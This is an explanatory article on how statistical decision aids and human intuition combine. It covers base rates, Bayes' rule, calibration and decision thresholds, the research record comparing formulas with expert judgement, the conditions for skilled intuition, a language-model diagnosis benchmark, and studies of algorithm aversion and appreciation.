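# Statistical predictions and human intuition in shared decisions

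## Probabilities, intuitions and decision aids

A decision aid is any system that gives a person a score, an alert, a probability or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors consult such systems about a patient's risk of cancer, judges about the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and child-protection workers about families reported to them by phone. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous is also using one. The system's estimate comes from frequencies in past data. The person's judgement often comes from experience, from how closely the case resembles others, and from what they observe in person. Researchers in psychology, medicine, law and computer science have studied how people use these estimates alongside their own judgement. People sometimes reject sound advice or accept bad advice, and the person and the system together do better than either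 would alone only under some conditions.

Most of the ideas that this research takes for granted fit into one medical example.

### A positive test

Suppose 1,000 women attend breast screening and 10 of them have cancer. The mammogram is positive for 9 of those 10 and for 89 of the 990 healthy women. Of the 98 women who test positive, 9 have cancer, so a woman with a positive result has about a 9% chance of having cancer. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023) use these round numbers for teaching in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, but the numbers are not far from practice. In 2011, Germany's screening programme recalled 8.6% of first-time participants and 3.2% of the others for further examination, according to *Chances and risks in medical risk communication*.

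The 10 in 1,000 is the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the relevant group before anyone knows anything about the individual case. It explains why the answer is so low for a test that catches 90% of cancers. The test is wrong about only 9% of healthy women, but they outnumber those with cancer 99 to 1.

Bayes' rule gives the same result, and it is easiest to use with odds (the number ill against the number healthy):

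odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The odds of illness before the test are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the rate of positive results among the ill divided by the rate among the healthy, here 90% divided by 9%, which is 10. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 10 to 99, and 10 out of 109 is again about 9%. The rule works because the number of ill women with a positive result is 90% of the ill, the number of healthy women with a positive result is 9% of the healthy, and the odds after the test are the first number divided by the second.

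The odds form separates the base rate from what the test adds. If 1 in 10 women at a clinic for those who have found a lump has cancer, a positive result on the same test multiplies the odds by 10, from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a risk of 53%. Further evidence multiplies the odds again, but only by what it adds to the evidence already counted, so a second look at the same image would not multiply them by another 10.

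People find this hard, and their most common mistake is to leave out the base rate. Feufel and colleagues gave 577 final-year medical students two problems of this type, one stated in probabilities and the other in counts of people. About a third solved the first and 68% solved the second. After an hour of training, those figures rose to 64% and 89%. One problem was about poisonous mushrooms and the other about a choir, so part of the gap may come from the problems' content rather than their format. A meta-analysis of 35 studies, cited in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, also found better performance with counts than with probabilities, at about 24% and 4%.

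### Calibration, ranking and the individual

Anyone with enough patient records can check a decision aid's percentages. The aid is well calibrated if about 10 in 100 of the patients it gave 10% had the disease, about 30 in 100 of those it gave 30%, and so on. An aid's ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones is called discrimination and is separate from calibration. Statisticians usually measure it with the AUC (area under the curve), roughly the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

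An aid can be good at calibration or ranking without being good at both. One that gave all 1,000 women in the example a risk of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking them. Halving every figure from a good model would keep the patients in the same order but make every figure too low.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, show why calibration matters by comparing two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a check on 2 million patients, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776 respectively, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk and QRISK2 did not. With a cut-off of 20% for intervention, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, almost twice the 110 selected by QRISK2.

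Models can also easily lose their calibration. A model fitted in the lump clinic would still give 53% for a positive mammogram if it were moved to general screening, where the correct figure is 9%. It would still rank the women correctly, so a check of ranking alone would miss the error. Such checks are common. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores for heart surgery, reports that appraisals of machine-learning models across medicine have repeatedly found that developers omit calibration more often than any other measure.

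Even good calibration guarantees little about any one patient, for two reasons. One is chance. Of the 98 women "at 9%", 9 have cancer and 89 do not. The other is that a risk figure is a frequency in a group of people who share certain recorded features, and everyone belongs to many such groups. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, give figures for CA125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer. Of women at or above the cut-off of 35 units, 9% have the disease. For a woman exactly at 35, the risk is about 1%. At 38 units, it is 0.6% for a woman of 45 and 3.1% for a woman of 70. These figures are all correct, but they describe different groups. This difficulty is called the reference class problem.

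Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, tried to measure how much the modeller's choices matter for one person. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, then ran every model on the same 100 patients. The models differed in type, in how they handled missing data, in how the tumour was measured, in which hospital supplied the training data and in which patients were randomly sampled for training. They ranked patients very well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 to 0.93. But when each model was trained on 10,000 simulated patients, the central 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 in the worst case. When surgery was recommended at a risk of 10% or more, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether a given patient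 should have it. This figure was 1% when only the sample of training patients varied, so larger datasets would not remove most of the disagreement.

A careful statistician might reject some of those set-ups, and including them inflates the spread. But all the models used the same six predictors, which shrinks it. Barreñada and colleagues still think such models are worth using, because acting on them can improve results across many patients even when the figure for each patient is unreliable. That seems right, but it also means that a doctor who distrusts the figure for her patient isn't necessarily being irrational.

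### When to act

The woman with the positive mammogram is probably healthy. Whether to recall her for further tests depends on what the two possible errors cost. Call the cost of a false alarm F (a biopsy and some weeks of fear for a healthy woman) and the cost of a miss M. If her probability of cancer is p, recalling her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and sending her home has an expected cost of p × M. Recall is the better choice when

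p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Her 9% risk is above that, so "recall this patient" is correct advice even though she most likely has nothing wrong with her. The counts support the same decision, because recalling all 98 women produces 89 false alarms, while recalling none produces 9 misses, which are as bad as 171 false alarms.

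Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds, one between doing nothing and testing, and the other between testing and treating without a test. A test is useful for a decision only if its result can move the patient's probability of disease across a threshold, as the mammogram does when it raises a woman's probability of cancer from 1% to 9%.

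M is the extra harm of missing the disease compared with finding it, since patients whose cancer is caught suffer too. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) give an example for ovarian tumours. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% after a missed cancer, 15% after a detected one and 5% after needless surgery. The extra harm of a miss is then 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), about 6%.

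The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold how bad someone considers a missed case relative to a false alarm. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In 2015 NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England and Wales, lowered its threshold for urgent cancer referral from 5% to 3%. By the same calculation, this raised the implied weight of a missed cancer from 19 false alarms to about 32. Nicholson and colleagues report that the 3% threshold came from a clinical consensus that balanced earlier diagnosis against the burden on patients and the health service.

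Anyone who turns a probability into advice decides, knowingly or not, how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Developers often pick the threshold that produces the fewest errors in their data, which treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unneeded operation. For the tumour model that Wynants and colleagues examined, that threshold was 31%, at which the model detected 88% of the cancers and flagged 15% of the benign tumours. At a threshold of 6%, it detected 98% of the cancers but flagged 39% of the benign tumours.

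A woman with a 6% risk of cancer and a woman with a 95% risk both get the same recommendation, "recall". If a patient dreads a biopsy and would count a miss as only five times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold is 1/6, about 17%. At 9% she should stay at home, but she can't work that out from the recommendation. Her doctor has a similar problem if he knows something the model does not use. If that information cuts the odds of cancer to a third, a risk of 9% falls to about 3% and the advice should change, but a risk of 95% falls only to 86% and the advice should stand. Wynants and colleagues favour showing the risk itself when there is time to talk, and accept fixed groups with fixed recommendations in emergencies.

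### What intuition delivers

Experienced people also tend to decide on "recall" directly, without first estimating a probability of 9%. Intuition here means a judgement that comes quickly, without steps the person can report, usually by recognising a pattern. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, endorse this account, although Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuitive judgement and Gary Klein its successes. They take it from Herbert Simon, who held that a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, which supplies the answer. One of their examples is nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first could not say how they knew.

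The best-known field evidence comes from *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), which is based on interviews with 26 fire commanders who averaged 23 years' experience. The researchers identified 156 moments at which a commander could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the commander recognised the situation as typical and knew what to do. Commanders compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of cases. One officer led his crew into a burning house and directed water at what looked like the seat of the fire. The water had little effect, the room grew very hot and strangely quiet, and he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues infer that the heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect did not together fit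 any pattern he knew. They relied on commanders' memories and did not study whether the decisions were correct, so the interviews are much weaker evidence of how well commanders decide than of how they decide.

That officer's intuition was to get out. He did not estimate the probability of a collapse, and a 10% chance would have been reason enough to leave. His order therefore already combined the likelihood of a collapse with the consequences, much as a machine's recommendation does. Recognition brings a category or an action to mind, but not the count of similar cases that ended differently, which is needed to estimate a probability.

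People asked for a number may only be converting their impression into one. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, who read fluently at the age of four. Most people asked to guess her final grade average think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading, though the two are only loosely related.

People are more likely to form a story when the evidence is long and complicated. Hastie and Pennington, psychologists who studied jurors, argue that jurors build a narrative to explain the facts heard at trial and base their decision on it rather than on the raw evidence. An extra detail can make a story more coherent, but it can only lower the probability that the whole story is true. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on the consistency of the information rather than its quality. How much trust an expert's intuition deserves depends on whether the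 work offers reliable cues and the chance to learn them.

### Forms of decision aid

Decision aids differ in how much of the weighing they leave to the person, and a score leaves most of it. If the score is a probability, such as the 9%, the user still has to judge how bad the consequences of each choice could be. A score on a scale, such as 7 out of 10, gives only a ranking until someone publishes how often people who score 7 have the outcome.

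An alert appears only when a score passes a preset threshold. Otherwise the user sees nothing, and may read that as an all-clear. In the screening example that would nearly always be right, since only 1 of the 902 women with a negative result has cancer. The choice of threshold can depend on clinicians' workload as well as the consequences for patients. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a hospital programme that shows clinicians, for several thresholds, how many alerts to expect, what share of them would be true and what share of cases they would catch, so that they can choose a threshold with their workload in mind. One way to choose is by the number of alerts per true case, for instance two or three. The mammogram in the example produces about eleven, so a team with that rule would reject it, even though it is worth acting on at a 5% threshold.

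A recommendation names the action, with the threshold and the costs already inside it.

A conversational answer, such as a chatbot's, can contain any of these along with reasons, and the user can reply to it. The woman who dreads a biopsy can say so and ask whether the advice changes, which she cannot do with a printed "recall". But the answer is connected prose, closer to a juror's story than to a table of frequencies. A percentage in it may not be based on any count of past cases, so its calibration needs to be checked separately.

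## Statistical prediction compared with expert judgement

Psychologists have compared experts with statistical rules for more than seventy years, usually by giving both the same information about a person and checking each prediction against what later happened. Statistical prediction, which uses a fixed rule or a fitted model, is traditionally contrasted with clinical prediction, which an expert makes in their head. The rule usually does at least as well, even when it is very crude. But most of the evidence comes from one kind of task, and experts have a better record on some others.

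### The record since 1954

Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, opened the debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians with statistical formulas in predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 1966 Jack Sawyer extended the comparison to studies in which only the clinician had certain information, for instance from an interview, and still found no advantage for the clinician. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion in 1989 from a larger set of comparisons.

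In the best-known meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the results of 136 studies and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians at predicting human health and behaviour. Of these studies, 63 favoured the formula, 65 showed no difference and 8 favoured the clinician. Since nearly half were ties, the safest claim is that formulas rarely do worse than clinicians. That is still a good reason to use a formula, because applying it to another case costs almost nothing.

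The formula's advantage was largest on a mixed group of tasks, including predicting throat infections, job turnover, suicide attempts and the length of psychiatric hospital stays. The eight studies in which clinicians did better have no field or type of clinician in common. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), attribute these results to chance and to clinicians having had more information than the formula. An expert may be right to depart from the formula in a "broken-leg case", where the expert knows a decisive fact that the formula does not use.

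Grove and colleagues could count a study only if someone had turned the evidence into numbers or categories and could measure the outcome, conditions that suit a formula. A fire commander's sense that a floor is about to give way would be hard to test this way. They also left out forecasts of non-human events such as the weather. Their result therefore holds for noisy predictions about people from a written record, which is much of what courts, clinics and admissions offices do.

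### Crude rules

Even a poor formula can predict better than experts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate their graduate students some years after admission. Dawes measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when predictions have no linear relation to the outcome and 1 when they follow it perfectly. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the professors' later ratings, although only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings. A regression, which finds the weights that best fit past data, reached .38 with three cues: a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. When Dawes put the three cues on a common scale and gave them equal weight, the correlation was .48.

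Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan had made the same comparison in five sets of data. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for each method, averaged over judges where there were several. The regression figures come from cases the researchers had not used to fit the weights.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
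|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (29 clinical psychologists) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades (80 Illinois students) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades (41 Oregon students) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Professors' later ratings (Oregon admissions committee) | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Value of ellipses, set by the experimenters | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

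Dawes and Corrigan fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour, and drew the sizes of the weights at random 10,000 times for each data set. On average, the random rules did better than the judges in four of the five data sets and equalled them in the fifth.

A prediction rule loses little accuracy when its weights are some way from the best ones, because two rules that use the same cues in the same direction mostly produce similar scores. Suppose that two cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. One rule scores people by X + 2Y and the other by 2X + Y. The covariance of the two scores is (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 4, and the variance of each is 1² + 2² = 5, so the scores correlate at 4/5, or .80. If the cues are positively correlated, as test scores and grades usually are, the correlation between the two scores is even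 higher.

Adding cues together also cancels part of the error in each. If each of M cues correlates r with the outcome and c with every other cue, their sum correlates with the outcome at

M × r / √(M + M(M − 1) × c)

Four cues that each correlate only .30 with the outcome, and .20 with one another, give a sum that correlates .47 with it.

Regression predicts better than equal weights when it has enough data, which Dawes puts at 15 to 20 cases per cue. The psychiatric data set had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score, and regression predicted much better. The two data sets on student grades had 90 students and 10 cues, or 9 students per cue, and equal weights predicted better.

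Someone with no data on outcomes can still build such a rule if they know which cues matter and in which direction. When a doctor challenged Dawes to predict how well he and his wife got along, Dawes proposed subtracting their rate of fighting from their rate of lovemaking. He then obtained records for 42 couples. Of the 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. The couples reported both their happiness and these rates themselves, so the close fit may be partly an artefact. But in a second sample, the difference between the rates correlated .40 with rated happiness, although neither rate alone was a significant predictor.

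These rules are far from accurate in absolute terms. A correlation of .38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in professors' ratings, compared with under 4% for the committee's predictions. Dawes recalls a dean who dismissed a similar gap by saying that twice nothing is nothing. Dawes replied that the rest of the variation may not be predictable at all, since chance plays a large part in a young person's career. He answered people who thought the studies had used the wrong experts by pointing out that, of the 29 clinical psychologists, 5 did better than equal weights and none did better than regression.

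### Models of experts

The second column of figures in the table is the most surprising, because it comes from the judges themselves. Lewis Goldberg, the psychologist who collected the data on psychosis and neurosis, used regression to estimate the weight each clinician gave to each of the 11 test scores. He then applied each clinician's weights mechanically to new patients. For 26 of the 29 clinicians, the model was more accurate than the clinician it was based on, even though Goldberg had fitted it to the clinician's opinions rather than the true diagnoses. Researchers call this result bootstrapping.

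A model of a clinician predicts better than the clinician because it applies the clinician's usual weights every time. The clinician may give more weight to one score today and to another tomorrow, depending on mood, fatigue or the previous patient. If these departures are unrelated to the true answer, they can only reduce accuracy. The Illinois students' predictions correlated .33 with real grades, while models of those students correlated .50. If everything the models left out was unrelated to real grades, a typical student's usual weights explained only about 44% of the variation in that student's predictions, since (.33/.50)² is about .44.

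But random weights did about as well as the weights taken from the judges, so the judges' useful knowledge was of which cues to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes concludes that experts are better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then judged the overall severity. Their overall judgements had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival.

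Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified about 74% of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified about 72% correctly. This result depended on how the ratios were prepared. When Goldberg later reanalysed the data after correcting for the ratios' very uneven spread, 72% of the models did better than the officers they imitated.

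### Noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. They had underwriters at an insurance company price the same cases independently. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

Medical judgements can vary even more widely. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians, including some heads of department, how likely a patient was to have colon cancer after a positive test for hidden blood in the stool. They were all told that 0.3% of people screened have the cancer, that the test detects half of those cases, and that it is wrongly positive for 3% of people without it. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, while the correct answer is just under 5%.

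Experts often disagree with each other, so the outcome of a case can depend on who is on duty. A single expert may also judge the same case differently on different occasions, and only this second kind of noise explains bootstrapping, in which a model of an expert's judgements predicts better than the expert. A formula removes both kinds because it always gives the same answer to the same inputs. A meta-analysis that Kahneman and Klein cite found that this consistency accounted for much of the advantage of algorithms over people. But a formula with a wrong weight repeats its error every time, in every office that uses it, while the errors of independent experts partly cancel out.

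### Base rates and resemblance

The rest of the formula's advantage comes from errors that experts tend to make in the same direction. Meehl thought one of these errors, neglecting base rates, partly explained the clinicians' poor record.

In 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested whether people consider the makeup of a group when they judge one of its members. They told some participants that a set of short personality sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. One sketch described a man who cared little for politics and liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles. Participants estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. Their estimates averaged about 55% among those told there were 70 engineers and about 50% among those told there were 30.

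Bayes' rule requires a much larger gap between the two groups' answers. Before anyone reads a sketch, the odds that the man is an engineer are 70:30 in one group and 30:70 in the other. The sketch multiplies both odds by the same amount, so the first should still be 5.4 times the second. If people in the second group are right to say 50%, people in the first should say about 84%. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that participants judged how closely the man resembled an engineer, which does not depend on the proportion of engineers.

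Baseball scouts made a similar mistake despite years of practice. Kahneman and Klein cite Michael Lewis's account of scouts and managers who missed important facts about players and gave too much weight to their appearance. A fitted model is less prone to this error, at least in the population its data came from, because those data already reflect the base rate.

Doctors make the same mistake with test results. David Eddy gave physicians almost the same mammogram problem as the one about 1,000 women, but with a test that detects 80% of cancers instead of 90%. About 95 out of 100 put the woman's risk of cancer after a positive test between 70% and 80%, when the correct answer is 7.8%. Eddy's sample was informal. The doctors' answers were close to the 80% detection rate, so they seem to have reported how often cancer produces a positive test instead of how often a positive test means cancer.

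### Counting cases instead

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) doubted that people are so bad at Bayesian reasoning, and suspected that researchers had been presenting the information in an unhelpful form. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, they imagine an old physician in a society without writing. She remembers 8 people who had a certain symptom and a certain disease, and 95 who had the symptom without the disease. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, the chance that he has the disease is 8 / (8 + 95), or 7.8%. She can safely ignore the base rate because the counts already contain it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies.

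They gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 such problems, including Eddy's. An answer counted as Bayesian only if it was exactly right after rounding and the student's written working showed a valid method. When the problems gave the usual three probabilities (the base rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate), 16% of answers were Bayesian. When they gave the same information as natural frequencies, 46% were. Students often left out the base rate. Of 433 answers to the probability version, 129 came from methods that did so, and 69 were Bayesian.

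Some of the benefit of frequencies comes from having fewer steps to work through, so the explanation that human minds evolved to count cases is not the only one. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also tried a shorter version that saved some arithmetic by giving the chance of having both the disease and a positive test, and the chance of a positive test overall. The share of Bayesian answers rose from 16% to 28% with probabilities but only from 46% to 50% with frequencies. The counts also have to show the size of each group. In a second experiment, with 15 students, changing the wording from "a probability of 1%" to "1% of women" did not help.

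Practising doctors benefit too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of physicians' answers to four diagnostic problems were Bayesian when the information came as frequencies. This is a large improvement over Eddy's physicians, and it means that hospitals can partly fix what looked like a defect of the mind by printing frequencies instead. More than half the answers were still wrong, however, on problems that a formula solves exactly. In practice, doctors have also seldom kept an accurate count of the patients who had the symptom and turned out to be well.

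Gigerenzer's second defence is that simple rules of thumb, which he calls fast and frugal heuristics, can match complicated models. In Libby's bankruptcy data, for example, a regression on the financial ratios classified about 78% of firms correctly. Dawes found that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, was right for 48 of the 60 firms, or 80%, and only 9 of the 43 loan officers did better. The ratio's lead over the regression was only about one firm, and Dawes chose the ratio after the results were known. Even so, the example supports simple rules more than it supports the officers' judgement, because they had that ratio along with four others, and most did worse than they would have by using it alone.

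### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They add that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but his feeling of certainty did not fade.

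A fire commander at an ordinary house fire meets both conditions for reliable intuition. Buildings usually give some physical warning before they collapse, and the commander soon sees whether the floor holds. But the commander's intuition may fail in a burning skyscraper with hidden damage to the heat shielding on its steel frame, because the commander hasn't been able to learn the relevant signs from earlier fires.

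Weather forecasters meet the conditions for some predictions but not others. They are good at predicting temperature and rain, which they forecast routinely and can check within a day or so. They are less good at predicting hail. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in a profession. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at judging signs of fraud. A hospital or court therefore needs to assess its staff's expertise separately for each type of judgement.

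Long-range political forecasting does not meet the first condition. Philip Tetlock followed experts' predictions of political and economic events for about fifteen years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that large historical developments depend on too many accidents for anyone to foresee them, so more experience would not help. Feedback is also slow and easy to explain away, so forecasters can stay confident.

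Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century physician was known for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he gave them the disease, which seemed to confirm his hunches. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked". Admissions committees face a milder version of this problem because they see how the students they chose turn out but never learn how the rejected ones would have done.

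These conditions also explain Grove's results. Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas have a clear advantage when cues are weak, because people overlook weak cues or use them inconsistently. Formulas also do better when a task is almost perfectly predictable and human attention occasionally lapses, as with automatic trains at airports. Where cues are strong and feedback is good, people usually find the cues, and Kahneman and Klein know of no study in this tradition in which clinicians missed a highly valid cue that the formula used. A formula also needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar past cases and a world that does not change too quickly.

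### Current AI systems

Language models can now attempt to decide what to look for, a job that all these comparisons leave to the expert. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, turned 304 difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step test. The doctor or AI system began with a brief description of the patient and had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order before naming a diagnosis. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model reached 80% accuracy, while the 21 practising doctors who took part averaged 20% on a subset of the cases.

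Newer models have overtaken o3, but the gap in this test is weaker evidence about ordinary practice than its size suggests. The doctors were generalists working on cases that a hospital would send to specialists, and they could not search the internet, open a textbook or ask a colleague. The journal also selects cases that are unusual and instructive. None of the patients was healthy or had a minor complaint that would clear up on its own, so the test could not measure false alarms among such people. A system that is excellent at naming rare diseases might still order too many tests for people in a normal waiting room, where almost no one has those diseases.

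## Why people reject statistical advice

Kahneman recalls that clinical psychologists reacted with hostility and disbelief to Meehl's findings that simple formulas could match them. Scholars passed on similar stories for decades, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that these stories were widely accepted long before anyone tested them.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice where one would accept equal or worse advice from a human. A doctor who ignores a risk score because its developers fitted it to patients unlike hers is not averse to algorithms, since she would also ignore a colleague who had seen only those patients. To demonstrate that someone is averse, a researcher has to know how accurate the algorithm is compared with the human alternative, and whether the person would have accepted the human's advice. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024),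 in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, also count "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human in the abstract without clear evidence about which performs better, though such a preference may be a reasonable guess.

### After the model errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the paper that introduced the term, reports five experiments. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers. They read real business students' application data and forecast each student's performance as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model also forecast the students' performance from the same data.

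The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus in a round of ten. They earned $1 for each forecast that came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

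The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, and betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen how the model performed were much less likely to choose it than those who had not. People who had seen both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose it, even though 83% of them across the five experiments had seen the model do better than the human. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on themselves.

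The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which the model's error was about half that of people, but the effect was smaller. Among those who had seen the model do better, it was not statistically significant in the first run, with 410 people, but it was significant in a repeat with 1,036. In another experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it, but overall they chose it more often than people choosing between the model's forecasts and their own. So some of the apparent aversion to the model is probably confidence in one's own judgement.

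Losing confidence in the model made people's expectations more accurate. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17. The true figures were about 6 and 2. People who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own lowered their expectations to 16 and 9, but still expected the model to do nearly twice as well as they would. Many of them then made the mistake of betting on themselves anyway. Across the experiments, most people who reported equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human.

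The business school Chicago Booth reports that Berkeley Dietvorst, who works there, thinks people reject an algorithm's advice because they treat human judgement as the default. They ask whether the algorithm meets some target, when they should ask whether it is better than the person it would replace. On a hard task, the best available algorithm can miss the target and still be better than the person.

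### Near-perfect answers and a little control

People seem especially reluctant to use algorithms for tasks whose outcomes depend heavily on chance. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) report nine studies with 4,820 participants. They attribute this reluctance to people being bothered a lot by the first few points of error and less by each further point.

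An example shows why this favours the riskier method. Suppose a person's dissatisfaction with a forecast is the square root of its error. If a model always misses by 16 points, the person's dissatisfaction is 4. A human forecaster who is exactly right half the time and misses by 36 points the other half has a larger average error, 18 points. But the person's average dissatisfaction is only (0 + 6) / 2 = 3, so they prefer the human. If the task were predictable enough for the model to miss by only 1 point, dissatisfaction with it would fall to 1 and the person would prefer the model. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes the same trade-off, in which people accept a higher chance of very bad forecasts for a higher chance of very good ones.

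That can be a sensible trade when only a near-exact answer is worth anything, as in a competition with a single prize, but it is a poor one for a hospital planning its beds. Wanting a near-exact answer can't fully explain the 2015 results, because in the larger airline experiment people in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Even among those who thought this, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

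People may also dislike being unable to change a forecast that looks wrong. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to estimate 20 high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. They told everyone that a statistical model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts.

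People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by less than 5 on average. In a later experiment in the series, the size of the permitted adjustment made no difference to how many people chose the model, even when it was very small. Adjusting a good forecast often makes it worse, but participants who could adjust still forecast more accurately than those who could not, because so many more of them used the model. Only 32% of those who could not adjust the forecasts chose the model. They had not seen it make any mistakes, so being told its average error was apparently enough to put them off.

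Employers could use this finding somewhat cynically, by giving staff a control that changes almost nothing. The more useful interpretation is that people want to be able to handle exceptions. But if they can adjust a prediction by only a few points, someone who knows a decisive fact missing from the model can't make the large correction needed.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg and colleagues found that people who had not seen an algorithm make mistakes gave its advice more weight than advice from other people, the reverse of algorithm aversion. In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read some advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from other people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way from their first guess towards the advice, and the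 others moved 30%. The pattern was similar when participants forecast which songs would be popular and whether two people would be attracted to each other. Logg and colleagues also asked other researchers to predict the results, and those researchers expected participants to give more weight to advice from people.

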